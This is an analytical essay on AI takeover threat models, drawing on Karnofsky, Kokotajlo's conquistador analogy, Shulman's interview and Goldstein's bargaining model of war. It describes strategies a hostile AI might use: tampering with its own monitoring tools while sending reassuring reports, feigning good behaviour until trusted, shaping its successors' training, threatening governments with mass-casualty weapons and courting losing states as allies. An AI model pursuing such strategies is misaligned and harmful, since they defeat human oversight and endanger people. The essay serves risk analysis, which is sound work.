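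Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who investigated the attack for METR, had a similar problem. They had six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records of what the agents did (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have caught any. If people need AI to watch AI, the balance of power depends on whether the AI doing the watching is honest. Using another developer's model would be a sensible precaution.

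Rivalry between states could help or hinder a takeover. A government that feared another country's AI would watch that country's data centres and might attack them if it thought a headquarters was forming. But rivalry makes people slower to switch AI off. If only one country shut down its copies, it would lose much of its research and perhaps its defence, while its rival kept both. Hostile copies could exploit this by looking useful to each government and warning it about falling behind.

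The copies might also fail to cooperate. A few honest copies could expose a plot, and the silence of 1,200 agents does not show that 300 million would stay silent. If each copy independently had a 0.25 per cent chance of alerting a human, there would be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 1,200 did so, but 300 million copies would produce about 750,000 warnings. Even if only one copy in a million reported the plot, people would receive about 300 warnings, although they might dismiss them.

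This calculation probably makes betrayal look too likely. Copies of one model share the same training, so they tend to make the same choice in the same situation. If one would keep quiet, most of the others probably would too. Karnofsky's 300 million copies all come from a single model, which makes their cooperation more plausible. But an AI population spread across the economy would be more mixed, and models from different developers or years have less in common.

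### Skill without hands

Although the copies would have no bodies, Karnofsky argues that they could hire people, control robots remotely and make money. He compares them to a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who try to bring down civilisation using only the internet. People would be right to fear such a population, but the comparison leaves out the copies' greatest weakness. Unlike people on another planet, who would grow their own food, the copies would run on electricity from the civilisation they were attacking.

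Numbers also help much less with physical work than with thinking. Suppose a factory takes two years to design and three years to build and test. If *n* copies share the design work perfectly, the project takes

2/*n* + 3 years.

A thousand copies would finish the design in less than a day, but the factory would still take three years. Another 300 million would make almost no difference. They might save a lot of time by finding a design that was easier to build, but they would still have to wait for concrete to set and for people or robots to install the machines. The copies would gain most from work that stays inside a computer. If they found a way to run ten times as many copies on each chip, which would require no construction, the original 300 million would need about 3 million H100s and 4 gigawatts.

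Human allies could do the physical work that AIs can't, but Karnofsky has since become more doubtful about how easily AIs could persuade people. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview from July 2025, he said that a million extra scientists would speed up a field of research a great deal, whereas a million extra experts in persuasion would achieve very little. Political campaigns spend huge sums but rarely change many votes. He worries more about AI companions, which might win people's loyalty over a long time. If 1 per cent of the world's population did whatever a companion asked, the AI would have about 80 million helpers. That is more than the tens of millions of people who, by Cotra's guess, keep AI running today, but most of the helpers would not be the power engineers and chip workers the AI needed.

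### Karnofsky's later view

By 2025 Karnofsky saw coordination as one of the main obstacles to a takeover, especially between AIs at different companies. He still thought people would be in great trouble if nearly all AIs wanted to take over, even for different reasons, and more so if the AIs were far more capable than humans. But he also took seriously the possibility that only some AIs would be hostile. If several responsible companies could use their AIs to find and stop the hostile ones, and had most of the world's resources on their side, he thought they would probably win.

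He also described how he would act if he were a hostile AI that was good at writing code but not yet superhuman. He would start by doing nothing wrong. People would come to trust the AI, put it in charge of more and more, and make it more capable, until "things are over before they start". This would work best if later AIs shared its goals, since otherwise it would have to act before it was replaced.

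Karnofsky thinks an AI with such a deadline would do best to interfere with the training of its successors so that they became more like it. It might also try to reach agreements with other AIs, or secure a small safe place from which to make deals and plans. The safe place resembles the headquarters in his 2022 post, but he now gives it a more modest purpose.

Karnofsky considers an early biological attack one of the worst moves the AI could make, unless the weapon were far more destructive than any known pandemic. The attack would not give the AI control of the world, and would make people as angry and alert as possible while they could still slow the AI down or shut it off. Even if they left it running, they would trust it with less. Once a much more capable AI is out to get you, he said, "you are just in a lot of trouble". He wants developers to make takeover very hard while AI is still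 roughly at human level, so that people can use its work to prepare for more powerful systems.

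## Cortés in Mexico: a small force that depended on local allies

Karnofsky's AI copies would need human allies for their buildings, power and repairs. The Spanish conquest of the Aztec Empire is the usual historical evidence that such a dependent force can win. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 450 men and needed local help to feed them, yet he took the Aztec capital two years later. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later worked at OpenAI, compared the conquest with an AI takeover in a 2020 essay for AI Impacts, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The essay also covers Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Inca Empire, and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

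Kokotajlo argued against the idea that an AI starting in one laboratory would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined to take over. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which a small force wins a battle, gains allies and uses their help to win a bigger one. The conquistadors had a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded and fought among themselves. Their weapons were better than their opponents', but not overwhelmingly. He infers that an AI only somewhat more capable than its rivals might take over too. In the AI Impacts essay, he pictures people with AI advisers defeating people without them, until the advisers are the real rulers. He adds that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI.

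### Five days of maize

Cortés reached the Gulf coast on 21 April 1519. He founded a settlement against the orders of the governor of Cuba and scuttled his ships so that his men could not desert. The Totonacs, who lived on the coast under Aztec rule, became his first allies. In mid-August he marched inland with about 300 Spaniards, 40 or 50 native warriors and 200 native porters, according to anthropologist Ross Hassig's *Timing and the Conquest of Mexico* (2016).

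Mexico had no wheeled vehicles or draught animals, so the porters carried almost everything. A 2007 article on HistoryNet estimates that half of them could carry 5,000 pounds of maize, enough to feed 550 people for less than five days at two pounds each per day. The other half could carry enough ammunition for 7 to 12 hours of hard fighting. Towns along the route fed the expedition until early September, when it reached Tlaxcala, a confederacy of four provinces at war with the Aztecs.

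The Tlaxcaltecs attacked the Spaniards. After about three weeks, more than 45 Spaniards were dead, most of the others were wounded, and food was running out. Hassig thinks the Tlaxcaltecs could have destroyed the expedition by continuing to fight. Instead they offered an alliance. They had been losing a long war against the Aztecs and had just seen Spanish guns and crossbows break up their own formations, which armies with similar weapons could rarely do to each other. The Spaniards were too few to exploit a gap in the Aztec line, but Tlaxcala's much larger army could.

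Tlaxcala's rulers were also competing with one another. In *Xicotencatl*, a study of the Tlaxcaltec general, Hassig argues that one king, Maxixcatl, gained by making peace with the Spaniards, because victory would have raised the standing of his main rivals, the general and the general's father. This rivalry, which Cortés probably did not understand, helped him survive.

### The seizure of Moctezuma

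In October the Spaniards massacred the nobles of Cholula, a city that had recently switched its alliance from Tlaxcala to the Aztecs. Cortés claimed to have uncovered a plot. Hassig finds no good evidence of one and thinks the Tlaxcaltecs probably prompted the attack, which tested their new Spanish allies and removed a nearby enemy.

Cortés entered Tenochtitlan, an island city of perhaps 200,000 people, on 8 November 1519. The Aztec ruler, Moctezuma, let him in. Six days later Cortés took him hostage and ruled through him until the following summer. Taking Moctezuma hostage was the closest the campaign came to a single strike, and at first it worked well. A few hundred men gained control of an empire without a battle because its officials kept obeying their ruler.

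That control lasted only as long as the obedience did. In April 1520 the governor of Cuba sent an expedition under Pánfilo de Narváez to bring Cortés back. Cortés marched to the coast with 266 Spaniards, defeated Narváez largely through bribery, and took over his men. While he was away, the 80 Spaniards he had left in the capital slaughtered unarmed people at a religious festival, and the city rose against them. Cortés returned on 24 June with about 1,300 Spaniards and 2,000 Tlaxcaltec warriors, and the Aztecs trapped them all in a palace.

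The Spaniards fled on the night of 30 June, with almost no food left. During the escape and retreat, they lost all their cannons and more than 860 men, about three in five. Moctezuma died too, and the sources disagree about much else that happened that night. According to *The Reconquest of Mexico* (Fitch, 2004), the survivors complained that people near the Tlaxcaltec border made them pay for food and water with the gold they had saved.

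Fewer than 500 Spaniards reached Tlaxcala, which could easily have destroyed them. The young general Xicotencatl argued for ending the alliance. The rulers kept it, but Cortés was now bargaining from a much weaker position than in 1519, and they demanded more in return, including lordship over Cholula and two other cities. Within weeks he was attacking one of those cities, Tepeyacac.

### Smallpox and the siege

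Smallpox, which arrived with Narváez's expedition, reached the Valley of Mexico in October 1520. Hassig estimates that it killed about 40 per cent of the population of central Mexico within a year. The dead included Moctezuma's successor, Cuitlahua, who had ruled for a few months, and Maxixcatl, the king in Tlaxcala who had most consistently backed the Spaniards.

Cortés started back towards the capital on 28 December. One of his allies was a contender for the throne of Tetzcoco, the empire's second city. When they arrived there, its king fled, and Cortés gained a base on the shore of the lake around Tenochtitlan. Tlaxcaltec workers cut and shaped the timber for 13 sailing ships, and labourers dug a long canal to float them to the lake. Between January and April 1521, Cortés attacked three cities in the valley and had to retreat from all three.

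The siege began on 22 May. Three armies advanced on the causeways to the island, each with about 200 Spaniards and 20,000 to 25,000 native allies, so at most one soldier in a hundred was Spanish. The ships protected the causeways and stopped canoes from bringing food and water into the city. On 30 June the Aztecs captured 68 Spaniards in one battle, and many of the allies went home. But the siege continued, and the last Aztec ruler, Cuauhtemoc, surrendered on 13 August, nearly 28 months after Cortés landed.

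Cortés therefore conquered Mexico despite depending on local allies, but that dependence made a quick victory impossible. The Spaniards had to fight, retreat and renegotiate, and Tlaxcala could have ended the expedition in both 1519 and 1520. The conquest resembles an AI takeover that requires a campaign and repeated bargains more than one achieved in a single strike.

### Who conquered Mexico

In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, Matthew Restall rejects the story that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples. The archaeologist David Carballo agrees in *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), writing that native allies provided tens of thousands of warriors, knowledge of the country, food and a safe place to retreat. *Making Historical Arguments*,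 from a Macmillan university textbook, adds thousands of porters and food suppliers to that list. Hassig suspects that native leaders, rather than Cortés, commanded the large armies.

The surviving accounts need careful reading because nearly everyone who wrote them wanted something from the Spanish crown. Conquistadors exaggerated their deeds to win land and money. A Tlaxcaltec picture history shows native warriors rescuing the wounded Cortés on 30 June 1521, and *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest* points out that his own account omits the rescue. But the Tlaxcaltecs also had a reason to advertise their loyalty, since they were negotiating for self-government.

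This history weakens part of Kokotajlo's explanation. He doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment and training would have taken over Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards must have had better strategy and diplomacy as well as better technology, probably because they had practised on earlier conquests. If Hassig is right, however, the most important diplomacy was Tlaxcala's. The Tlaxcaltecs chose the alliance, probably steered the Spaniards to Cholula and set new terms when Cortés was desperate.

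This may make the case more worrying, because an AI would not need exceptional powers of persuasion if a government losing a war came to it for help. It would need something the government badly wanted and could not make for itself, as Tlaxcala wanted the Spaniards' guns and crossbows.

A dependent force can gain leverage over the people it depends on, as Cortés did. Shortly before the siege he hanged the Tlaxcaltec leader Xicotencatl for desertion. Hassig doubts the charge, because other allies came and went without punishment. By then the ships were ready and Tetzcoco was providing troops and supplies, so Cortés could risk offending some Tlaxcaltecs. An AI supplied by two governments could likewise threaten either of them more safely than an AI supplied by only one.

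### Luck and disease

Kokotajlo considers the objection that he picked unusual successes. He replies that three such conquests from one small region within a few decades are unlikely to be a coincidence, and that he found Afonso only after predicting that a third case would exist. This is a reasonable reply to the charge that the Spaniards got lucky, but it does not show how often such attempts work. When asked about failures, he guessed that between half a dozen and a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas and died of starvation or something similar. Cortés nearly failed too. If he had even odds of surviving each of the fighting in Tlaxcala, the flight from the capital and the final siege, an expedition like his would succeed one time in eight.

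In a comment on the essay, Matthew Barnett argued that disease explains the American conquests far better than technology or strategy does. He noted that Europeans failed to conquer African societies, which had immunity to Old World diseases, until the late nineteenth century. Kokotajlo at first conceded that his lesson might hold only in times of chaos, but withdrew this after reading three histories. He pointed out that Afonso succeeded without a plague, though Afonso wanted only ports and had more support from home.

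The dates give each of them some support. Smallpox reached the valley more than a year after the alliance with Tlaxcala and almost a year after Cortés seized Moctezuma, so it can't explain either event. But the only time Cortés fought the capital before the epidemic, he lost badly. He also had far fewer allies then, so it is hard to say how much the disease contributed to his later victory.

Cortés did not plan the epidemic, and an AI could not count on similar luck, but it could wait for a war or some other crisis before acting. A deadly epidemic would be a poor choice for an AI that still needed people. Most people in central Mexico farmed, so the survivors could still supply maize and porters after 40 per cent of the population died, but a power grid or chip factory that lost 40 per cent of its specialists might stop altogether.

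### Reinforcements

Cortés had help from outside Mexico, some of it unintended. HistoryNet estimates that later landings multiplied the number of Spaniards perhaps eightfold, though only about half survived. Cortés lost more than 860 men and still put 600 into the siege, which he could hardly have done without the men who came with Narváez and afterwards. His force was so small that even a few hundred newcomers mattered, though Kokotajlo is right that Spain never sent more than a small part of its strength.

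An AI could add copies much faster than Spain could send ships, and could replace lost copies as long as it kept its weights. But the Aztecs could not attack Cuba or Spain, whereas people can reach every data centre. Unless an AI had first secured a headquarters of the kind Karnofsky describes, it would have no base safe from attack.

Cortés could also replace his suppliers more easily than an AI could replace a chipmaker. Any town with surplus maize could feed him for a few days, so if one refused, he could sack it or try the next. But chips last for years, so an AI might not need new ones during a short campaign.

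### What the allies expected

It was reasonable for the Tlaxcaltecs to side with Cortés. Carballo explains that, in their experience, a victorious city demanded taxes and obedience but left local rulers, religion and trade alone. They expected the new order to be much the same and had never seen Spain's more direct kind of empire. Hassig says native leaders saw the Spaniards as part of their own older struggles and learned too late that Cortés did not share their aims.

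People today can read about Tlaxcala, and many already fear that an AI would break its promises, but a desperate government might accept the risk anyway. Suppose it has a 20 per cent chance of surviving a rival's attack alone and a 60 per cent chance with an AI's help, and considers betrayal by the AI no worse than defeat. It should accept help unless it thinks the chance of betrayal after victory is greater than two in three. If it had a 50 per cent chance alone, it should refuse if it thought the chance of betrayal was greater than one in six. An AI looking for human allies would therefore do best to approach governments that expect to lose. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies AI takeover, uses the conquest to argue that human factions might do much of the work of subjugating humanity.

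Betrayal by an AI could be much worse than what happened to Tlaxcala. The Spaniards wanted tribute and labour, so they needed living subjects, and they worked through native elites for years after 1521. Tlaxcala kept some self-government for the rest of the century. In the interview *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that an AI might not value the people it conquered in this way. The AI's need for human workers would protect its allies only until robots could do the work, so an ally that understood this would have good reason to limit how many robots it helped to build.

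## Shulman's AI that threatens governments and trades with them

Tlaxcala could have ended Cortés's expedition on two occasions, and he could do little to prevent this until he found other suppliers. An AI that relied on people for power and repairs would have the same problem, so it would have reason to make refusal worse for them and cooperation more attractive. In his 2023 interview with Patel, Carl Shulman describes how it might do both.

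Shulman's story begins with hacking. The tools that developers use to train, monitor and restrain AI are all software, so an AI that took over its own servers could alter those tools and send people reassuring reports. If nobody noticed, it could keep working normally while people built robots that it would later control. Shulman also considers an AI that acts before those robots exist, because it expects a newer model to replace it or fears that someone will uncover the hack. That AI still needs people, so it has to bargain with them. He put the chance of a forcible AI takeover at one in four or one in five, depending on the day, but that estimate covers every route, and he gave no separate figure for this one.

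### Why knowledge comes before equipment

At this stage the AI can do an enormous amount of thinking but has almost no equipment of its own, so Shulman expects it to favour methods that need a lot of knowledge and few machines. He makes a similar point about computing, where better software speeds up every existing chip but a better chip design helps only after somebody has made new chips.

For example, an AI could steal money online, as North Korea's government already does, and use it to hire people who did not know whom they were working for. Patel objected that someone has to open the bank account in person, and that the financial system is full of delays and rules. Shulman replied that tens of billions of dollars would not buy a national army anyway. He had in mind small physical jobs that the AI needed done quietly.

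Shulman thinks the same reasoning applies to weapons of mass destruction. Biological weapons depend more on scientific skill than nuclear weapons do, and need no uranium mines or centrifuges. The Soviet biological weapons programme took about 50,000 people and, in his view, achieved little because the science of the time was not good enough. RAND's extinction study found that an AI would need human helpers or very capable robots for the physical work, so even this threat would depend on people at the start, though perhaps on only a few.

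### The threat, the demand and the offers

Shulman's AI would begin by showing that it could kill most people in the world, which would make governments hesitate to destroy its data centres. In Smith and colleagues' exercises, players thought it worth isolating any data centre that might be compromised, whoever had launched the attack, but nobody had threatened to kill their citizens if they did. Shulman says that dealing with such an AI would be like dealing with a hostile nuclear power, not a criminal.

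The AI would then ask people not to interfere while it built robots and factories that could keep running without them. It might promise to treat people well afterwards, but they would have no good way to tell whether it meant it. Patel suggested that governments would rather lose most of their population than lose all power to the AI, since its aim would obviously be takeover. Shulman answered that governments would be comparing certain death now with an uncertain future in which they might catch up or the AI might keep its word.

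Suppose an attack on the data centres would definitely disable the AI. Let *p* be the chance that the AI carries out its threat in response, and *q* the chance that leaving it alone ends just as badly. A government does better to attack if *p* is less than *q*. A government that puts *p* at 30 per cent and *q* at 50 per cent should therefore attack, but it should wait if the AI's promises persuade it that *q* is only 20 per cent. Threats raise *p* and promises lower *q*, so the AI gains from both. The case for waiting is stronger if the attack might fail.

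Shulman calls this a starting position and says it would not be enough for a takeover. A dependent AI needs to be left alone, but it also needs its power crews and technicians to keep coming to work. If the threat became public, some of them would flee or refuse to work, whatever their government told them.

The AI could get willing help by offering countries that had fallen behind in the AI race the technology to catch up. In return, they would provide land, workers and buildings for its servers and robots. Shulman suggests that if the United States and its allies were ahead, the AI might approach North Korea, China or Russia. He thinks the knowledge it could sell might be worth as much as the planet.

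The AI could also make its partners' existing weapons more effective, for instance by finding targets in sensor data more accurately. Shulman cites the American-led invasions of Iraq, where he thinks the casualty ratio was about 100 to 1, largely because one side's weapons were better aimed. A partner this strong would be too dangerous to attack, so it could protect the AI's factories on its territory. The AI would gain a workforce and an army without building either, much as the conquistadors did through their local allies.

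The AI could also threaten to kill leaders who refused to cooperate, and if it had broken into enough computers, it might know where they were at any time. A head of government can order thousands of people to keep a power grid running, so the AI would have to coerce one person instead of a whole workforce. But a frightened leader might tell someone about the threat, and ministers or generals might remove a leader whose orders made no sense.

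In a harsher version, the AI carries out its threat but protects everyone who surrenders. People would see that only those who surrendered survived. This would leave the AI with some workers, whereas killing everyone would leave it with none. The survivors would still have to include enough of the right specialists, and the AI would have to keep power stations and supply routes working while people nearby were dying.

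Patel asked whether people could resist an AI government the way the Taliban and the Viet Cong resisted better-armed opponents. Shulman thinks those insurgents survived because the occupying armies limited their own violence and could not watch everyone. He says an AI could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones. Such surveillance might well prevent an armed revolt, but it would be less useful against a technician who deliberately botched a repair.

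### Would it carry out the threat?

If a dependent AI killed most of humanity, it would lose the people who kept it running, so a government might not believe its threat to do so. The nearest evidence comes from research on nuclear blackmail. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* (Perkovich, 2017) reviews a book by the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann on threats of force between states. The book relies on the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between deterrence, which discourages someone from taking an action, and compellence, which makes someone change what they are already doing.

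Sechser and Fuhrmann examined 210 attempts at compellence between 1918 and 2001 and found that states with nuclear weapons got their way 20 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for states without them. In an earlier article, *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), they explained that nuclear weapons are not useful for conquest and that punishing anyone with them also harms the state that uses them. A dependent AI's weapon would have the same faults. It could not capture a power station in working order, and using it would kill technicians the AI depends on.

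Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, think the sceptics go too far, because most of the threats in such studies did not involve nuclear weapons. They found only ten demands since 1945 that a state backed with a nuclear threat. About 30 per cent succeeded, though ten cases are too few to say much about the true rate. They argue, citing Japan's surrender in 1945, that a threat is more likely to work if it takes the target by surprise and the target cannot do nearly as much damage in return.

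An AI's threat would probably surprise governments too, and an AI fighting for its survival would worry less than most states about its reputation. But the Japanese case is a weak precedent for a bluff, because the United States had already destroyed two cities. The United States also didn't depend on Japanese workers for its electricity, as a dependent AI would on human workers. And Japan could not hope to destroy the United States, whereas people could still shut down the AI.

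The AI's threat is most believable as a response to an all-out attack on its servers, because if people were about to destroy every copy, the AI would have little left to lose by retaliating. It would need machines or human helpers elsewhere that could act after the servers stopped, and governments would have to believe it had them.

Smaller steps would be much harder to deter. If a government disconnected one of fifty equally large data centres, the AI would have to choose between losing 2 per cent of its computing power and killing the people it needed. The government could then disconnect another. Suppliers could deliver less diesel each week, and technicians could take longer over repairs. None of these steps would be worth the AI's own destruction, but together they could shut it down.

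Shulman answers that mutual destruction may deter a rogue AI less than it deters a government. Developers constantly create and delete running copies during training, so a trained AI is unlikely to care much about any one copy. It might accept losing nearly all its copies if a few survived with the means to rebuild.

Those copies would need a seed factory, meaning a remote site with enough equipment to make tools, use them to make better tools, and eventually rebuild a whole industry. Shulman imagines something like a future 3D printer, less efficient than today's specialised supply chains but flexible enough to make more parts than it loses to decay. Byrnes's scavenging robots would also have to make more parts than they lost. An AI with several such sites could use its weapons on everyone else and survive.

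Shulman is probably right that an AI might not mind losing copies, but this does not help it if every copy needs the same power grid. He admits that the seed factory is "a very extreme technological demand". With current technology the factory would have to be very large, and to make it smaller, the AI would first have to develop much better technology.

An AI with a working seed factory would already be self-sufficient, or close to it, and would have much less need to bargain. Its threat would therefore become more believable as its need for people declined. Before it had a seed factory, it could bluff, because governments could not be sure that none existed, and even a small chance might make them cautious. But the AI might have to show them some of its equipment to convince them, which would help them search for the rest.

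### Why would a government say yes?

Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. He hoped that even China and Russia would refuse, and found it easier to imagine the AI posing as a criminal gang that wanted to rent servers. Shulman replied that the AI could argue that nobody had asked its consent to human rule, that it had nothing against people, and that it would give up very little by treating its partners well later. It could start by offering technology with obvious, immediate benefits, so the partner would not have to rely on promises. It could also point out that another government might accept if this one refused.

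That last argument is the strongest, because the AI needs only one government to agree. Suppose 20 countries have enough industry to be useful, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of accepting. The chance that at least one accepts is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent.

If each of 20 countries has only a 1 per cent chance of accepting, the chance that at least one accepts is 18 per cent. If only three countries have what the AI needs and each has a 5 per cent chance of accepting, it is 14 per cent. The number of useful partners may be small, because a very poor country could offer land and labour but few chips and little spare electricity. These calculations also assume that governments decide independently, but a government that expected its rival to accept would be more tempted to accept first.

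Governments could reduce this temptation by agreeing to report any offer they received and to inspect one another's large data centres. Players in exercises that Smith and colleagues ran thought the United States would need to cooperate quickly with China against a rogue AI. But when they suspected that China was behind the attack, they thought the United States should prepare for conflict with it. An AI making secret offers to several governments would have good reason to encourage that suspicion.

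Patel gave an example that weakens his own objection. Lyndon Johnson convinced Southern conservatives for decades that he was on their side. They helped him rise, and as president he did much of what they had hoped he would prevent. Clever and experienced people can therefore help someone who will betray them. But Johnson had many years to earn their trust. An AI that had just threatened to kill billions of people would find it much harder to earn trust, at least with any government that knew about the threat. The AI's strategy needs both threats and promises, and its threats would make its promises less believable.

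As with Tlaxcala, the governments most likely to accept an AI's offer would be those that expected to lose a war. People could also make offers to AIs. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes compensating early misaligned AIs for helping to make later ones safe, although neither side can easily make promises the other would believe.

### How persuasive AI is now

Shulman assumes the AI would negotiate far better than any human politician. But he warns that persuasion is not "a magic weapon", because people are often hard to persuade, and he treats it as one tool among several.

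AI has since become very persuasive in short conversations. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 people. Three of them compared how much AI and human persuaders could change someone's opinion on a question of British policy. Each person rated their agreement on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed the question by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had prepared for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points more than a conversation about an unrelated topic did, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

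In the fourth experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers. After a conversation, each person could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21 pence.

Much of AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost immediately, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to messages of roughly human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. A government considering an AI's offer could take weeks to decide, ask its own experts and refuse to read long messages. That would remove some of the advantage, though the AI could also use the time to prepare better arguments.

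The effects also faded. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. The fundraising conversations had no detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. An AI that needed people to build factories for a year or more could not rely on persuading them once. It could talk to them every day, but nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would preserve or strengthen the effect.

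These experiments are weak evidence about the deals Shulman describes. The stakes were low, the participants were strangers, and nobody tested experienced negotiators or politicians. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI, whereas a leader receiving such an offer would usually know that it came from a dangerous machine. Changing someone's view of a policy by a few points is also very different from persuading them to hand over land, workers and power stations.

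Whether listeners thought a persuader had lied had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false. This is worrying for officials who would have to judge an AI's promises. They could test many of its claims about technology, but not a promise about what it would do once it no longer needed them.

### Why the AI would prefer to hide

Shulman accepts that an AI would be most vulnerable early on. The number of giant data centres is limited and people can identify them, so if an AI revealed itself while it still relied on them, governments would know what to target. The global supply chain would also limit what the AI could do next, although Shulman thinks the supply chain is mainly useful because governments can use it to regulate AI beforehand.

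Patel asked whether a very large model could hide on a gaming computer. Shulman replied that storage is cheap but running the model is harder. If its weights took up 80 terabytes and each chip had 80 gigabytes of fast memory, the AI would need

80,000 ÷ 80 = 1,000 chips

just to hold one set of weights in memory. A warehouse could house that many, and they could work on many tasks at once, but the AI would still need electricity and repairs. It might transfer many of its skills to smaller models, though these would not be able to do everything the original could.

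For these reasons Shulman expects an early takeover attempt to start in secret, if the AI can manage it. While the AI stays hidden, people maintain its data centres and build new ones without any threat or payment. Once it makes an open threat, any technician or supplier might refuse to help. The AI would therefore have most reason to bargain openly if people had already discovered it or were about to replace it. It would also have the least time then to build anything of its own.

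## Goldstein's bargaining model of war between AI and humanity

Governments facing an AI like Shulman's would have to choose between attacking it and making a deal. Political scientists have long studied the same choice in conflicts between states. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why sensible governments sometimes go to war instead of making a deal. Both sides lose lives and money in a war, so if they could foresee how it would end, they could agree to that outcome in advance and keep what the fighting would have destroyed.

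In *Will AI and humanity go to war?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's model to a conflict between people and AI. He considers AIs that want things people do not want them to have, can anticipate what others will do, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He leaves out AIs that are far stronger than people, because they would have no reason to bargain. An AI that still needs human power stations fits his assumptions well, since people could hurt it badly. War here means any large and violent conflict, including a strike or campaign by the AI and an attempt by people to shut it down by force.

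### The bargaining range

Suppose that an AI and humanity dispute a prize worth 1, such as control of the world's energy, land and computers. If they fight, the AI wins the whole prize with probability *p*. War also costs the AI *a* and people *h*, both measured as fractions of the prize. War is therefore worth *p* − *a* to the AI and 1 − *p* − *h* to people. If they make a deal that gives the AI a share *x*, people keep 1 − *x*. Both sides prefer the deal to war when

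*p* − *a* < *x* < *p* + *h*.

With *p* = 0.6 and *a* = *h* = 0.3, both sides do better with any AI share between 0.3 and 0.9 than with war. The width of this bargaining range is *a* + *h*, the two sides' combined losses from war, so some deal exists whenever fighting causes losses. In Fearon's example, two people dividing $100 can each pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each of them, so both do better with any split that gives each person between $31 and $69.

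Dependence raises *a*, because a war that destroys power stations or drives away technicians also harms the AI. If the AI no longer needs people and *a* is 0.05, the range in the example runs from 0.55 to 0.9. If *a* is 0.6, the range starts at zero, and the AI prefers even a very bad deal to fighting. Heninger's suicide objection describes a more extreme case, in which the AI loses everything it values even if it wins.

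A wide bargaining range makes a deal easier to find, but the deal may still be bad for people. They control the whole prize today, yet in the example they would rather give up 85 per cent of it than fight. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, stresses that bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks failed, which for people could be much less than they had before AI.

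Goldstein uses a slightly different version of the model, in which war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize and the winner takes the rest. With *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.3, the range runs from 0.42 to 0.72. In this version, each side's expected loss depends only on its chance of winning. Fearon's version, which gives each side a separate cost of war, suits a dependent AI better, because a long blackout might stop the AI completely but leave many people alive.

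Fearon also assumes the two sides can divide the prize finely. This may not be true of an off switch, which people either have or don't have. Fearon replies that governments can usually offer something else in return for a concession, or even draw lots, as Mafia bosses have done to share out building contracts. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, adds that a lottery over something indivisible would always be better than a costly war, so the difficulty is that the loser might not accept the result. An AI that lost a coin toss over its off switch would still have a strong reason to disable it.

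### Disagreement about who would win

A deal can fail because each side expects to win. If both people in Fearon's example feel certain of victory, each thinks fighting is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy them. More generally, let *p*<sub>AI</sub> be the AI's estimate of its own chance of winning and *p*<sub>H</sub> people's estimate of the AI's chance. A deal that both prefer to war exists only if

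*p*<sub>AI</sub> − *p*<sub>H</sub> < *a* + *h*.

When war costs each side 0.3, their estimates of the AI's chance of winning can differ by almost 0.6 and still leave room for a deal. If the AI's cost, *a*, falls to 0.05, a difference of 0.35 is enough to prevent one. The AI's dependence on human industry therefore makes a misjudgement by either side less likely to lead to war.

Goldstein thinks people and AI are likely to badly misjudge their chances of winning a war. Nobody knows how to turn an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its chance of winning. States that have fought before can learn from the result, but people and AI have no such history, and biological weapons would not work on an AI. An AI's behaviour may also change in unfamiliar conditions. These difficulties alone would not cause a war if both sides made the same mistake, but Goldstein gives reasons to expect different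 mistakes. An AI may analyse evidence in ways that people do not, and either side may bluff. Many people may also assume that AI will always be an obedient tool. If they put its chance of winning at zero and expect to lose 0.3 by fighting, they will concede at most 0.3. An AI that puts its own chance at 0.7 will demand at least 0.4, so the two sides cannot agree.

According to Fearon, the two sides do not simply compare their evidence because each has a reason to misrepresent it. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan knew much more about both armies, but Russia had no reason to believe Japan's boasts, and Japan could not explain its plan without helping Russia defeat it. An AI could face the same problem. If its best weapon were a flaw in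 the software that runs a power grid, it could prove its strength only by revealing the flaw, which people would then repair.

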